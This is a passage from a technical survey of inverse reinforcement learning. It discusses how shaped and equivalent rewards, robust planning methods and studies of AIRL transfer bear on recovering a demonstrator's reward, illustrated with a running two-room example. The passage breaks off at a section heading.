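Fixing a representative can also speed up the search for rewards that fit. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents BO-IRL, a method for finding several such rewards. Checking each candidate requires solving a planning problem, so BO-IRL uses a Gaussian process to predict how well untested candidates will fit. Standard kernels assume that candidates with similar parameters fit similarly well and that the fits of distant candidates are unrelated, but equivalent rewards can have very different parameters.

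They therefore describe each reward R by how strongly it favors a demonstrated trajectory τ over random trajectories τ′ with the same start and length:

ρ(R) = exp(R(τ)) / [exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′))]

where R(τ) is the return of τ. Shaping changes the return of every long trajectory from the same start by practically the same amount, so it cancels. In the two rooms, the room reward gives each long trajectory from room 1 a return 1 higher than the imitation reward does. Every exponential is therefore e times larger, and the ratio is the same. With several demonstrations, each reward becomes a list of such ratios, and equivalent rewards land on one point.

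The table shows how often each method matched the expert's return and how many iterations it took on average, on a small grid and on a model of the road network in Borlänge, Sweden.

| Method | Grid, success | Grid, iterations | Roads, success | Roads, iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BO-IRL with the projection | 70% | 16 | 100% | 2 |
| BO-IRL with a standard kernel | 50% | 30 | 80% | 9.5 |
| Bayesian IRL | 80% | 630.5 | 80% | 98 |
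| AIRL | 70% | 70.4 | 100% | 80 |
| Guided cost learning | 40% | 277.5 | 80% | 375 |

The comparison with the standard kernel is the fairest because both versions solve a planning problem at each iteration. AIRL and guided cost learning don't, and they take less computing time.

Searching longer did not always help. In a task where a robot gripper had to reach a target, BO-IRL had found a good reward function by iteration 11, one that rewarded the gripper only for being very close to the target. By iteration 90 it had found one that fitted the demonstrations better but rewarded being anywhere in a large region around the target, and the robot's success rate fell. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that blindly optimizing the fit can lead to poor policies. They suggest that people examine the different reward functions the search finds, which they could not do with a method that returns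 only one.

A reward is easier to examine in a simple form. Gleave and colleagues show two equivalent rewards for a 3-by-3 grid that look unrelated, one sparse and one with different numbers all over the grid. Nyanhongo and colleagues cite work by Jenner and Gleave (2022) on removing shaping as a preprocessing step. An engineer could, for example, search for the potentials that leave the fewest nonzero numbers. This resembles the sparsity preference in IRL, but the engineer already has a reward and is only trying to make it easier to read.

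Rewriting the reward is safe if she keeps the next state as an input, but she also has to check the impossible steps. Suppose a network has learned the imitation reward, and she adds shaping with potentials of −1 for room 1 and −2 for room 2. On the four possible steps, the result is exactly the room reward, so if she looked only at those, she would conclude that the network favors room 2. On the impossible steps, the rewritten reward still favors the routine. In room 1, it gives 0.5 for "switch" if the agent stays in room 1 and −0.5 for "stay" if the agent moves to room 2. An agent trained on this reward in the rewired rooms would remain in room 1.

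### Using the representative as a goal

The policy π in STARC's canonical form can be the demonstrator's own. Subtracting that policy's values then turns the room reward into the imitation reward, which is valid for comparing policies under the old wiring. Van der Laan and colleagues use log π for this purpose and call it a "pseudo-reward".

If the engineer recomputes STARC's canonical forms for the new wiring, using a π that presses buttons at random, the room reward's canonical form is 1/4 for each press that leads to room 2 and −1/4 for each press that leads to room 1. The imitation reward's canonical form is the negative of that. The two rewards had a STARC distance of zero before the rewiring, but now they rank every pair of policies in opposite order.

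IRL gives her only the equivalence class, not the demonstrator's actual reward. If she had that reward, she could avoid the problem by using canonical forms only for comparisons and giving the agent the original.

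## Keeping every candidate and hedging

An engineer who can't tell which reward is the demonstrator's can keep every reward that fits the behavior and look for a policy that does acceptably under all of them, or at least most. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue for this approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They point out that most existing methods in effect pick one of these rewards arbitrarily and plan as if it were the true one. These methods also don't estimate the loss if it isn't, so the engineer doesn't know whether she can safely deploy the resulting policy.

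### Minimizing the worst regret

The most cautious planner chooses the policy π that minimizes

max over R in F of [V\*(R) − V^π(R)]

where F is the feasible set, V^π(R) is the return of π under reward R in the new environment, and V\*(R) is the best return possible there. The bracket is the regret of π if R is the true reward.

Suppose the engineer has narrowed the candidates to the room reward and the imitation reward, and the electrician has swapped the wires. The imitation reward now gives −0.5 for every press that leads to room 2 and 0 for every press that leads to room 1. An agent that starts in room 1 and gets a return of G under the room reward therefore gets −G under the imitation reward. The best possible returns are 1 under the room reward and 0 under the imitation reward, so the agent's regrets are 1 − G and G. These always sum to 1, so no policy can guarantee a regret below 0.5.

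Several policies achieve that guarantee, but neither kind of demonstrator would want any of them. The agent can flip a coin at the start to decide whether to go to room 2 and stay there or remain in room 1. It can also wait one step before going to room 2, or visit room 2 for one step and then return to room 1 and stay there.

Averaging the two rewards with equal weights gives the planner even less guidance, because every policy then has a return of 0 from room 1.

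### Why the set needs a limit

The two candidates are a small part of the equivalence class. Let d = v(2) − v(1) be the difference between the free values. It is 1 for the room reward and 0 for the imitation reward. After the rewiring, the agent's regret from room 1 is (2d − 1)(1 − G) if d is above 0.5, and (1 − 2d)G if d is below 0.5. The data don't limit d in either direction, so every policy's worst-case regret is infinite.

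In their work on average rewards, Lazzati and Metelli found the same problem when the demonstrator is optimal. If the worst case is infinite for every policy, minimizing it doesn't rule out any policy. Worst-case planners therefore keep only part of the feasible set, such as the rewards whose values all lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that it isn't clear what bias this limit introduces compared with other limits.

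An engineer can calculate the bias in the two-room example. The table shows the best guarantee she can get for an agent that starts in room 1, and how much the resulting policy loses if the room reward is the true one.

| Equivalent rewards she admits | Lowest worst-case regret | Regret if the room reward is true |
|---|---|---|
| Only the room reward and the imitation reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All with values between −0.35 and 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
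| All with values between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| All with values between −1 and 1 | 1.31 | 0.56 |
| All, without a limit | Infinite | Anything from 0 to 1 |

The tightest limit comes with a guarantee of zero regret but leads to the worst outcome. The room reward's values are 1 apart, so they don't fit into a range of 0.7 even after the engineer subtracts a constant. Every equivalent reward that does fit keeps the agent in room 1. The limit acts as a prior that gives zero probability to every reward outside it, so it excludes the room reward before the planner starts.

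Limits also make the guarantees hard to interpret. Widening the range from 1 to 2 more than doubles the worst-case regret, even though the demonstrator, data and environment stay the same.

### Estimating what the data leave open

The worst reward for a given policy, the one that maximizes its regret, is usually hard to compute. The best achievable return is the largest of many linear functions of the reward, so the regret is convex, and maximizing a convex function over a large set can take a very long time. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm for the robust approach, Rob-ReL, avoids this by solving the simpler problem of how much better one given policy is than another.

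The difference between two fixed policies' returns is linear in the reward. Rob-ReL finds the largest value M and smallest value m of this difference over the feasible set of rewards, then returns the midpoint (M + m)/2. The error is at most (M − m)/2, which Lazzati and Metelli call the "uninformativeness" of the data for the question. It depends on both the data and the question, since the same demonstrations can settle one comparison but not another.

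In an experiment with the algorithm Rob-ReL, a simulated person called Alice valued a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. Rob-ReL had to estimate how much she preferred always steering right on a road to always steering left, using one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. The true difference was 0.39. The evidence allowed any value from −0.62 to 1.02, and Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

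Halving the worst possible error is a modest gain, because the range still includes zero and so doesn't show which policy Alice prefers. But an engineer who saw the range would know to gather more evidence. In the rewired rooms, with only the two candidates, the same calculation for going to room 2 versus staying in room 1 gives a difference of 0 and a possible error of 1.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the absolute worst case with a bound that holds for most of the posterior. Their example is a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed. Before anyone uses it, they want to know how much worse its policy could be than the best one, and the robot could ask for more demonstrations if the answer is too high. The calculation has four steps:

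1. Draw many rewards from the posterior with Bayesian IRL.
2. For each reward, compute the regret of the robot's policy.
3. Sort the regrets from lowest to highest.
4. Read off the regret at a chosen percentile, moving up the list slightly to allow for the limited number of samples.

With 1,000 samples, a 95 percent confidence bound on the 95th percentile is the 961st smallest regret. This method also needs a limit on the scale of the reward, because multiplying a reward by 10 leaves the optimal policy unchanged but multiplies every regret by 10. Brown and Niekum therefore require the absolute values of the feature weights to sum to 1.

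They tested the bound in 200 random grids. With a single demonstration, it averaged 0.94 and was at least as high as the true regret 98 percent of the time. An older theoretical bound averaged 142.59 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. But they drew the true rewards at random from the same set of weights that their prior treated as equally likely, so the test doesn't show how the bound behaves with a poor prior. The bound often fell below the true regret when they trusted the demonstrator too much, using a setting suited to near-perfect demonstrators for ones who acted at random 20 percent of the time.

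They used a driving simulator to show why they prefer likely rewards to the worst conceivable one. The demonstrator avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. They computed two bounds for each of three policies. The second bound ignored how well a reward explained the demonstrator's actions.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from likely rewards | Bound from the worst reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
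| Stays on the road and ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last. It puts all the weight on the feature where the policy differs most from the demonstrator. Cars collide less often than they occupy a given lane, so the bound penalizes a preference for the right lane more than hitting cars.

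Within an equivalence class, this bound also depends on the prior. An observer who assigns 75 percent probability to the room reward and 25 percent to the imitation reward gets a 95th-percentile regret of 1 for going to room 2 after the rewiring. That regret falls to 0 if the observer assigns 97 percent to the room reward.

### Trading average return against risk

An engineer may want some protection against bad outcomes without planning only for the worst. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a method called BROIL for this. It chooses the policy that maximizes

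w E[ψ] + (1 − w) CVaR[ψ]

where ψ is the policy's performance under a reward drawn from the posterior, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is a measure from finance. At the 95 percent level, it is the average performance over the worst 5 percent of the posterior. With w = 1 the planner considers only the average, as in ordinary Bayesian IRL, and with w = 0 it considers only the bad cases.

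For any finite sample of rewards,

CVaR[ψ] = max over σ of (σ − E[max(0, σ − ψ)] / (1 − α))

where α is the level, such as 0.95. This turns the whole problem into a linear program over how often the agent takes each action in each state. Standard software solves such programs quickly, and BROIL handled thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

In one case study, a factory can replace a machine's parts or let it age. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Letting the machine age is cheaper on average but occasionally very expensive, especially when the machine is old. The planner never replaced parts with w = 1, but with w = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate weights greatly reduced risk while only slightly lowering average return.

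The engineer also has to decide how to measure performance. She can use the return itself, or the return minus what the demonstrator would have received under the same reward. In a second case study, a demonstrator crossed white cells and avoided red ones on the way to an exit, but never showed what to do in one corner of the grid. With w = 0, the planner that used the difference avoided red cells completely. The planner that used plain returns took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also have negative reward, and a long detour would then lose a lot of reward.

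The difference also matters in the two rooms. With 75 percent on the room reward, both versions go to room 2 after the rewiring if w is above 2/3. If w is below 2/3, the version with plain returns stays in room 1, while the other version, which subtracts the demonstrator's return in the original rooms, hedges and has a regret of 0.5 under each candidate.

With plain returns, the agent's choice can also depend on which of two equivalent rewards the engineer uses. The engineer could replace the room reward with the equivalent reward of −1 for each step that begins in room 1 and 0 for each step that begins in room 2. Every return from room 1 under this reward is lower by 2, so the bad cases now come from it instead of the imitation reward, and even the most cautious agent goes to room 2. Subtracting the demonstrator's return removes the problem, because that return is also lower by 2 and the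 difference stays the same.

Brown and colleagues found that BROIL had better average performance and lower risk than maximum entropy IRL and an older worst-case method. They measured performance and risk under the same posterior that BROIL optimized against, so the results are evidence that the optimization works, not that the posterior is right. They also say that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

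### Treating a written reward as evidence

The posterior can come from a reward function that a person writes, rather than from demonstrations. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the person wants instead of as the final objective. She chose it with certain environments in mind, so it may omit things that don't occur there.

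A cautious robot can then avoid anything new. Brown and colleagues mention a robot that keeps off an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava. They consider this excessive for a robot vacuum cleaner, which has little to lose from crossing a new carpet. But a self-driving car that sees an unknown object on the road has good reason to slow down or change lanes.

If the written reward counts as evidence only because it works in the environment it was written for, the ambiguity remains. When an engineer writes the room reward for the original rooms, her robot must also keep the imitation reward as a candidate.

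### Training one policy against many rewards

Linear programs don't work for large neural networks. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a network against a whole set of rewards with a method called PAGAR. The set contains every reward under which the best policy beats the demonstrator by no more than a chosen margin. Three learners then compete:

- The protagonist is the policy the engineer wants to use.
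- The antagonist is a second policy that tries to get the highest return under the current reward.
- The reward searcher looks through the set for a reward under which the antagonist beats the protagonist by as much as possible.

The gap between the two policies estimates the protagonist's regret, so the protagonist gradually learns to keep its worst-case regret low. Zhou and Li want a policy that is acceptable for the task, even if it isn't the best under any single reward. They call a reward aligned with the task if every acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable one. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal under such a reward, so they allow a margin.

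They prove that the protagonist is acceptable under two main conditions. The aligned rewards in the set must clearly separate good policies from bad ones, and some policy close to the demonstrations must have low regret under every reward in the set. They expect the first condition to hold more often in tasks with clear success or failure, such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. They consider it reasonable to assume that the demonstrator's own policy satisfies the second.

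That assumption holds in the original two rooms, where the demonstrator's policy has zero regret under every equivalent reward. After the rewiring, no policy has a regret below 0.5 under both candidates. If the engineer requires a regret below 0.5 under the true reward, PAGAR cannot find a policy that is acceptable whichever candidate is true. Zhou and Li report that PAGAR outperformed standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and in changed environments. Such results are possible when some policy is still good under every candidate after the change.

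The data don't determine the margin either. A small margin can exclude the true reward if the demonstrator was careless, and a large one admits rewards that have little to do with the task. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small margin and adjusting it based on how well the learned policy works, which requires a way to judge the policy without the true reward.

### Caution, cost and asking for help

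The most common objection to hedging is that it makes agents timid. Brown and colleagues give the example of a car that never merges onto a busy highway. Lazzati and Metelli also consider worst-case planning potentially too conservative and prefer an average. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) replies that an agent can limit its caution to where it is uncertain. If certain states are bad under almost all of the posterior, the agent can avoid them more consistently than an imperfect demonstrator did, and imitate the demonstrator elsewhere. This reply is weaker when the environment has changed, because imitation may then be risky, as it is in the rewired rooms.

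A more practical objection is that these methods take a lot of computation. BROIL's linear program is fast once the engineer has a sample from the posterior, but the usual samplers solve a new planning problem for almost every reward they evaluate. Brown and Niekum name this as a main limitation, as do Brown and colleagues. PAGAR avoids sampling, but it has to train two policies and a reward network together.

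More computation can't lower the 0.5 in the rewired rooms, but an agent that can ask questions has a better option. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses Brown and Niekum's bound to choose questions for the demonstrator that should reduce the high-percentile regret of the robot's policy. In the two rooms, the agent has to ask what she would press under the new wiring, because both candidates predict the same answers about the old wiring.

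## Which rewards deep inverse reinforcement learning recovers

An engineer could avoid the drawbacks of hedging and asking questions if deep IRL usually found the demonstrator's own reward, but researchers disagree about whether it does. Fu and colleagues report that AIRL, which builds the reward into a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, can recover rewards that still work after the environment changes. Gleave and colleagues ran AIRL on the same maze task, and new agents trained on its rewards did badly even in the original maze. Researchers disagree partly because they score learned rewards in different ways.

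### Four measures and what each one misses

Papers on deep IRL use four measures, often without separating them:

- The imitation score is the return, under the true reward, of the policy that the method trains alongside the learned reward.
- A correlation compares the learned reward with the true one across recorded steps or whole trajectories.
- A distance such as EPIC or STARC removes shaping and scale from both rewards before comparing them.
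- The retraining score is the return, under the true reward, of a new agent trained from scratch on the learned reward, in the same environment or a changed one.

Suppose the demonstrator in the two rooms has the room reward, and an IRL method returns the imitation reward. The table shows how the imitation reward scores when the agent starts in room 1.

| Measure | Score | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
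| Imitation score | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation over the four pairs of room and button | 0 | 1 |
| EPIC distance, steps possible under the old wiring | 0 | 0 |
| EPIC distance, all combinations of room, button and next room | 0.71 | 0 |
| Retraining score, old wiring | 1 | 1 |
| Retraining score, new wiring | 0 | 1 |

A high imitation score doesn't show which reward in the equivalence class a method has chosen, because every reward in the class leads to the same behavior. In adversarial methods, the score also doesn't show that the final reward alone would produce that behavior, because the policy has learned from a long sequence of changing rewards.

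A plain correlation has the opposite fault, because it penalizes shaping that would do no harm in the original rooms. Retraining in a changed environment is closest to what most users care about, but it covers only the changes the experimenters tried. Gleave and colleagues also point out that a new agent can fail because of its training algorithm, even when the reward is right.

### Random worlds, a moved wall and a disabled ant

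Fu and colleagues' simplest test uses randomly generated worlds with 16 states and four actions. The true reward is 1 for any action in one particular state and 0 everywhere else. When AIRL's reward could depend only on the state, it matched the true reward up to a constant. When it could also depend on the action, AIRL returned a shaped advantage function. Fu and colleagues then drew new transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The policy for the state-only reward was as good as the one for the true reward, while the one for the state-action reward was only slightly better than random action.

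We would expect this result from the two-room example, but random worlds are an easy case. A state-only reward can contain shaping only if, in each state, the average potential of the next state is the same for every action. With four actions in each of 16 states, that requirement gives 48 equations for 16 potentials. When transition probabilities are random, the equations almost never have a solution in which the potentials differ. Environments that people design have more structure. On the checkerboard, for example, giving black squares one potential and white squares another satisfies every equation.

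Fu and colleagues' harder tests involve retraining in changed environments. In one, a point must reach a goal in a small maze, and the experimenters move the wall to block the old path. Only AIRL's state-only reward consistently led new agents to the goal. The state-action rewards encouraged them to take the old path.

In the other test, a simulated four-legged "ant" has to run forwards after the experimenters disable and shrink two of its legs. The table gives average returns over five runs.

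| What the disabled ant used | Return |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from a method that compares whole trajectories | −43.4 |
| State-action reward from the same method | −44.8 |
| Policy copied by adversarial imitation | −58.8 |

The AIRL reward closed about half the gap between the copied policy and training on the true reward. The ant learned to turn its body and crawl on its hind legs, which the demonstrator had never done, so the reward must have contained something about moving forwards. The other method's results show that leaving the action out of the reward's inputs isn't enough. That method also did poorly in the original environment, and restricting the inputs can't fix a reward that never fitted the behavior.

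In Fu and colleagues' imitation tests, however, the state-action version of AIRL scored higher than the state-only version. With 50 demonstrations from an undamaged ant, the state-action version scored 1,238.6 and the state-only version 1,089.3. For Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the scores were 1,839.8 and 891.9, compared with 1,811.2 for the expert. An engineer who chose between the versions by imitation score would have picked the one whose rewards failed after the change.

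### The same maze with different results

Gleave and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards in the maze, then trained new agents on each reward. Two of the networks they included had much better information than an IRL method gets. One learned directly from the true reward's values, and the other learned from comparisons of trajectories ranked by the true reward. The distances in the table were computed on steps from a policy that acts at random.

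| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained alongside | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Network trained on reward values | 0.04 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Network trained on comparisons | 0.07 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both versions of AIRL did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward by imitation score, but they failed on every other measure in the table. EPIC distances can be converted into correlations between rewards with shaping removed. The correlation with the true reward was about 0.35 for the state-only reward and about −0.2 for the state-action reward. On steps taken by an expert, the state-action reward's correlation was about −0.7.

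Ambiguity alone can't explain these results. In theory, the state-action version of AIRL returns the demonstrator's advantage function, which should work in the original maze. The new agents' failure there suggests that training produced a reward outside the equivalence class. Gleave and colleagues think the learned rewards are reasonable on the steps the original learner took, but not on the different steps a new agent takes while still learning. Fu and colleagues had worried about the same problem.

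The two groups' results for the state-only reward are still hard to reconcile. A poor algorithm for training the new agents can't fully explain the difference, because the same algorithm worked on the true reward and on both of the better-informed networks. But training still worked better with the state-only reward than with the state-action one, and the distances rank the two rewards the same way whether the steps come from a random policy, an expert or a mixture of both.

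### Correlations that fall as imitation improves

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) extended AIRL to several agents, each with its own reward. The paper compared this method with a multi-agent form of adversarial imitation, treating the imitation classifier's output as a learned reward. Each method received 200 demonstrations of 50 steps.

In one task, an agent tries to reach a target while an adversary tries to work out which target it is and block the way. The table shows how strongly the learned rewards correlated with the true ones. Linear correlation measures how well a straight line relates the two, and rank correlation measures only how closely their orderings agree.

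| Measure | Adversarial imitation | Multi-agent AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Linear correlation, agent | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Linear correlation, adversary | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation, agent | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Rank correlation, adversary | 0.65 | 0.91 |

In a cooperative task where a speaker has to direct a listener to the right landmark, adversarial imitation closed 99.9 percent of the gap in return between random action and the expert. Yet the linear correlation between its learned reward and the true one averaged only 0.61.

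In a third task, three agents have to reach three landmarks together. Yu and colleagues tracked the correlations throughout training. The correlation for adversarial imitation started high and then fell sharply, while the one for multi-agent AIRL stayed high. Theory predicts the fall, because the classifier's output becomes constant as imitation approaches perfection. Stopping adversarial imitation early would therefore produce worse behavior but a better reward.

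The correlations for multi-agent AIRL are harder to interpret. Its reward takes the action as an input, so the data don't fully determine the shaping. Gleave and colleagues show that if trajectories begin in different states, shaping can push the correlation between two rewards' returns to almost any value. High correlations can also mislead. In their maze, returns under the state-only AIRL reward had a correlation of about 0.88 with the true returns on a mixture of random and expert episodes, yet new agents trained on that reward scored −27.3. Yu and colleagues' figures are therefore good evidence that adversarial imitation loses information about the reward, but weaker evidence that AIRL's rewards would be safe to train a new agent on.

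### Better imitation, worse transfer

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) defend AIRL against critics who had found that its rewards transfer badly. They argue that many of these critics used the wrong algorithm to train the learner. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the learner to maximize return. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for randomness. It can also reuse old experience, so it usually needs less data.

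On four standard tasks with simulated robots, AIRL imitated the expert faster and more accurately with SAC than with PPO. Zhang and colleagues then learned rewards with each algorithm and trained new agents on them in changed environments. They used five pairs of environments and five random seeds for each:

- Three pairs moved or added walls in a maze, including the change that Fu and colleagues had tried.
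- One pair disabled legs of the ant, as Fu and colleagues had done.
- One pair doubled the length of the ant's legs.

Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm trained the new agent. New agents trained with SAC on rewards learned with PPO did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in all five pairs. New agents trained with PPO on those same rewards did well in the original maze test but fell behind in the others.

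In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the algorithm that imitated best produced the rewards that transferred worst. For any use beyond the original environment, this result counts against their claim that a good policy cannot come from a bad reward.

They explain the failure with a theorem. If the true reward r depends only on the state, the state-only reward learned with SAC is

r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s) − γαE[H(π(·|s′))]

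where f is some function of the states, α is the weight of SAC's bonus and H is the randomness of the demonstrator's choice in the next state. The last term depends on how the demonstrator behaved under the old dynamics, so it can mislead an agent under new ones.

The experiments support the paper's conclusion better than the theorem does. The theorem assumes a demonstrator who simply maximizes return. In a finite environment, this demonstrator randomizes only between equally good actions, so the extra term is usually zero. The term would also be harmless in the two rooms, because even a demonstrator who slips does so equally often in both, which makes the term constant. The theorem shows one way SAC could distort a reward, but not how often or how badly it does.

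They also propose a new condition for when a state-only reward can be recovered. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrator's policy, and I the identity matrix. The condition is

rank(P − I) = number of states − 1

The rank condition requires that, wherever the demonstrator starts, it eventually ends up in the same part of the environment. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states, two of which the demonstrator never leaves. All the states are linked in Fu and colleagues' sense, but the example fails the rank condition, and Zhang and colleagues argue that AIRL can't recover the reward there.

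The rank condition isn't enough either. It holds in the two rooms with broken buttons, where every press leads to a random room, because P − I has rank 1, yet behavior there can't reveal a preference. The condition averages over the demonstrator's actions, so it can hold even when every action has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues also note that nobody can test the condition in practice, because the dynamics are unknown.

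### How much varies from run to run

When the data leave part of a reward undetermined, different runs of the same method can return different rewards, as they did in the two rooms when the starting values were random. An engineer can check for this variation without knowing the true reward.

Published experiments only partly show which rewards deep inverse reinforcement learning recovers. Fu and colleagues average their transfer scores over five runs, which can hide a mixture of successes and failures. Gleave and colleagues found that AIRL's rewards approached the true reward more slowly and less stably than the rewards from networks given more information.

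Zhang and colleagues also tested whether good results depend on exactly when training stops. They saved the learned reward at six points late in training, between 4 and 5 million steps for the maze and between 9 and 10 million for the ant. New agents did consistently well with all of them. This suggests that results are stable late in training, but the ant's reward was still changing after 4 million steps, so an engineer who stopped there would have used an unfinished reward. Without a true reward for comparison, she would need some other sign that training was complete.

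### Video games as an early failure

Tests on video games in 2018 showed that the methods of the time worked poorly on larger inputs. The usual input for an Atari game is a set of images containing 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for controlling a simulated humanoid robot, which researchers considered a challenging task. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) adapted AIRL to images and trained it on eight demonstrations per game from a simulated expert. This version never did better than random play on Atari games.

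They then added several changes to stabilize training. The most useful was training the classifier on more samples, including some from earlier policies. In Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions came close to the expert. In the Atari racing game Enduro, the expert scored over 400 points and the unmodified method scored none. The improved versions scored some points, and their agents learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars.

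Tucker and colleagues also found large variation in every version on Catcher, and little difference between rewards that could depend on the action and rewards that couldn't. But they measured only the policy trained alongside the reward. Two networks could have learned very different rewards and still produced the same score, so this result doesn't contradict the differences Fu and colleagues found after changing the environment.

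*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) cites 2018 tests, probably the same ones, as showing that leading IRL methods failed on Atari despite near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. The tested methods are now eight years old. The results also concern a more basic problem than choosing among equivalent rewards, since a method that can't match the expert's behavior hasn't found a reward that fits that behavior.

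### Networks that get the right reward for the wrong reason

Even a network trained on the true reward can learn an unintended rule. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward on steps taken by an expert. This isn't IRL, so their results are only a parallel, but the task was easier than IRL because the networks were given the true reward for every step.

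In one test, an agent moves through an 11-by-11 grid to a goal in one of two corners and receives a reward of 1 when it covers the goal. The network that predicted this reward took images from before and after each step as input. Its predictions were accurate, but a map of which pixels affected them showed that the image from before the step had little influence, even though the true rule uses that image to locate the goal. Michaud and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible, since the agent hides the goal when it stands on it.

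They checked this with images that could not occur in the original grid. When they removed the goal, the network output a reward close to 1. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two, it output a reward close to 0. With many goals, the reward was strongly negative.

In a grid with two goals, new agents trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network gave about 0 when an agent covered one goal and slightly less when both were visible, so covering a goal was still the best option. But if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, the same reward would send the agent to that object, and its true return would be zero. A retraining score from the original grid would have wrongly suggested that the network had learned the task.

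In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward network learned a similar shortcut. It relied mainly on the on-screen score, which changes at the same moment as the reward. In Breakout, the score changes one step later, so the network had to use the ball instead. The table shows the returns of new agents trained on the true and learned rewards. The score was always visible when the reward networks were trained.

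| Game | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the score made the Seaquest network's output much noisier, but the agent trained on it reached 58 percent of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 41 percent when the score was visible. The size of a change in a reward network's output is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent's behavior will change. Michaud and colleagues conclude that their tools can show what a network responds to but can't predict whether its reward will transfer.

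The same kind of mistake is possible in IRL. Suppose a car's dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network might learn to reward braking when the light is on, instead of braking for obstacles in the road. More data from ordinary driving wouldn't reveal the error, because the light and the braking always occur together.

### Which biases pull towards which rewards

The inputs to the reward network have the clearest effect. When the reward could depend on the action, Fu and colleagues recovered a shaped advantage in random worlds and rewards that encouraged the old path in a maze. Leaving out the action and letting a separate term absorb the shaping favors a reward that depends only on the state. Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that using SAC to train the learner can partly undo this by leaving traces of the old behavior in the reward.

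These experiments give little evidence that networks learn rewards that depend only on the state unless they are restricted to them. The rewards that transferred came from networks that did not receive the action as input. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the network that could use the action learned a reward further from the true one than the network that couldn't. To support the claim that a network's preference for simple functions removes shaping, an experiment would have to give the network the action and show that it learned to ignore it.

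The tests also favor methods that restrict the reward to states. In the random worlds, the true reward depends only on the state, so a state-only method has the right form by design. A demonstrator who followed a routine would be a much harder test, because a state-only method would still return the room reward in the two rooms.

Even the successful tests are small. The exact recovery took place in worlds with 16 states, and the transfer tests used a point in a maze and a simulated ant. The demonstrators in these studies were mostly programs trained on the true reward, so they behaved far more consistently than a person would. Skalse and colleagues write that it is typically unknown when a reward learning algorithm will, with high probability, learn a reward that is safe to optimize. Bayesian IRL could help by reporting the remaining uncertainty about the reward, but Gleave and Toyer noted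 in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments.

All four measures require the true reward, so an engineer with a real task can't compute any of them. She can easily check whether the agent behaves like the demonstrator, but every equivalent reward would pass that test.

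## Whether the simplest explanation of behavior is the intended one

So far the engineer has known how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions, but not what the reward is. Real people also plan badly in ways she may not know in advance, so she has to use the same behavior to infer both what a person wants and what mistakes the person makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the simplest explanation of the behavior doesn't get both right.

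In one of their examples, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and be judging his hand by the odds, so that she expects to win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be judging his hand by his confidence, so that she expects to lose. Both explanations fit her call, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

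### Behavior as a planner applied to a reward

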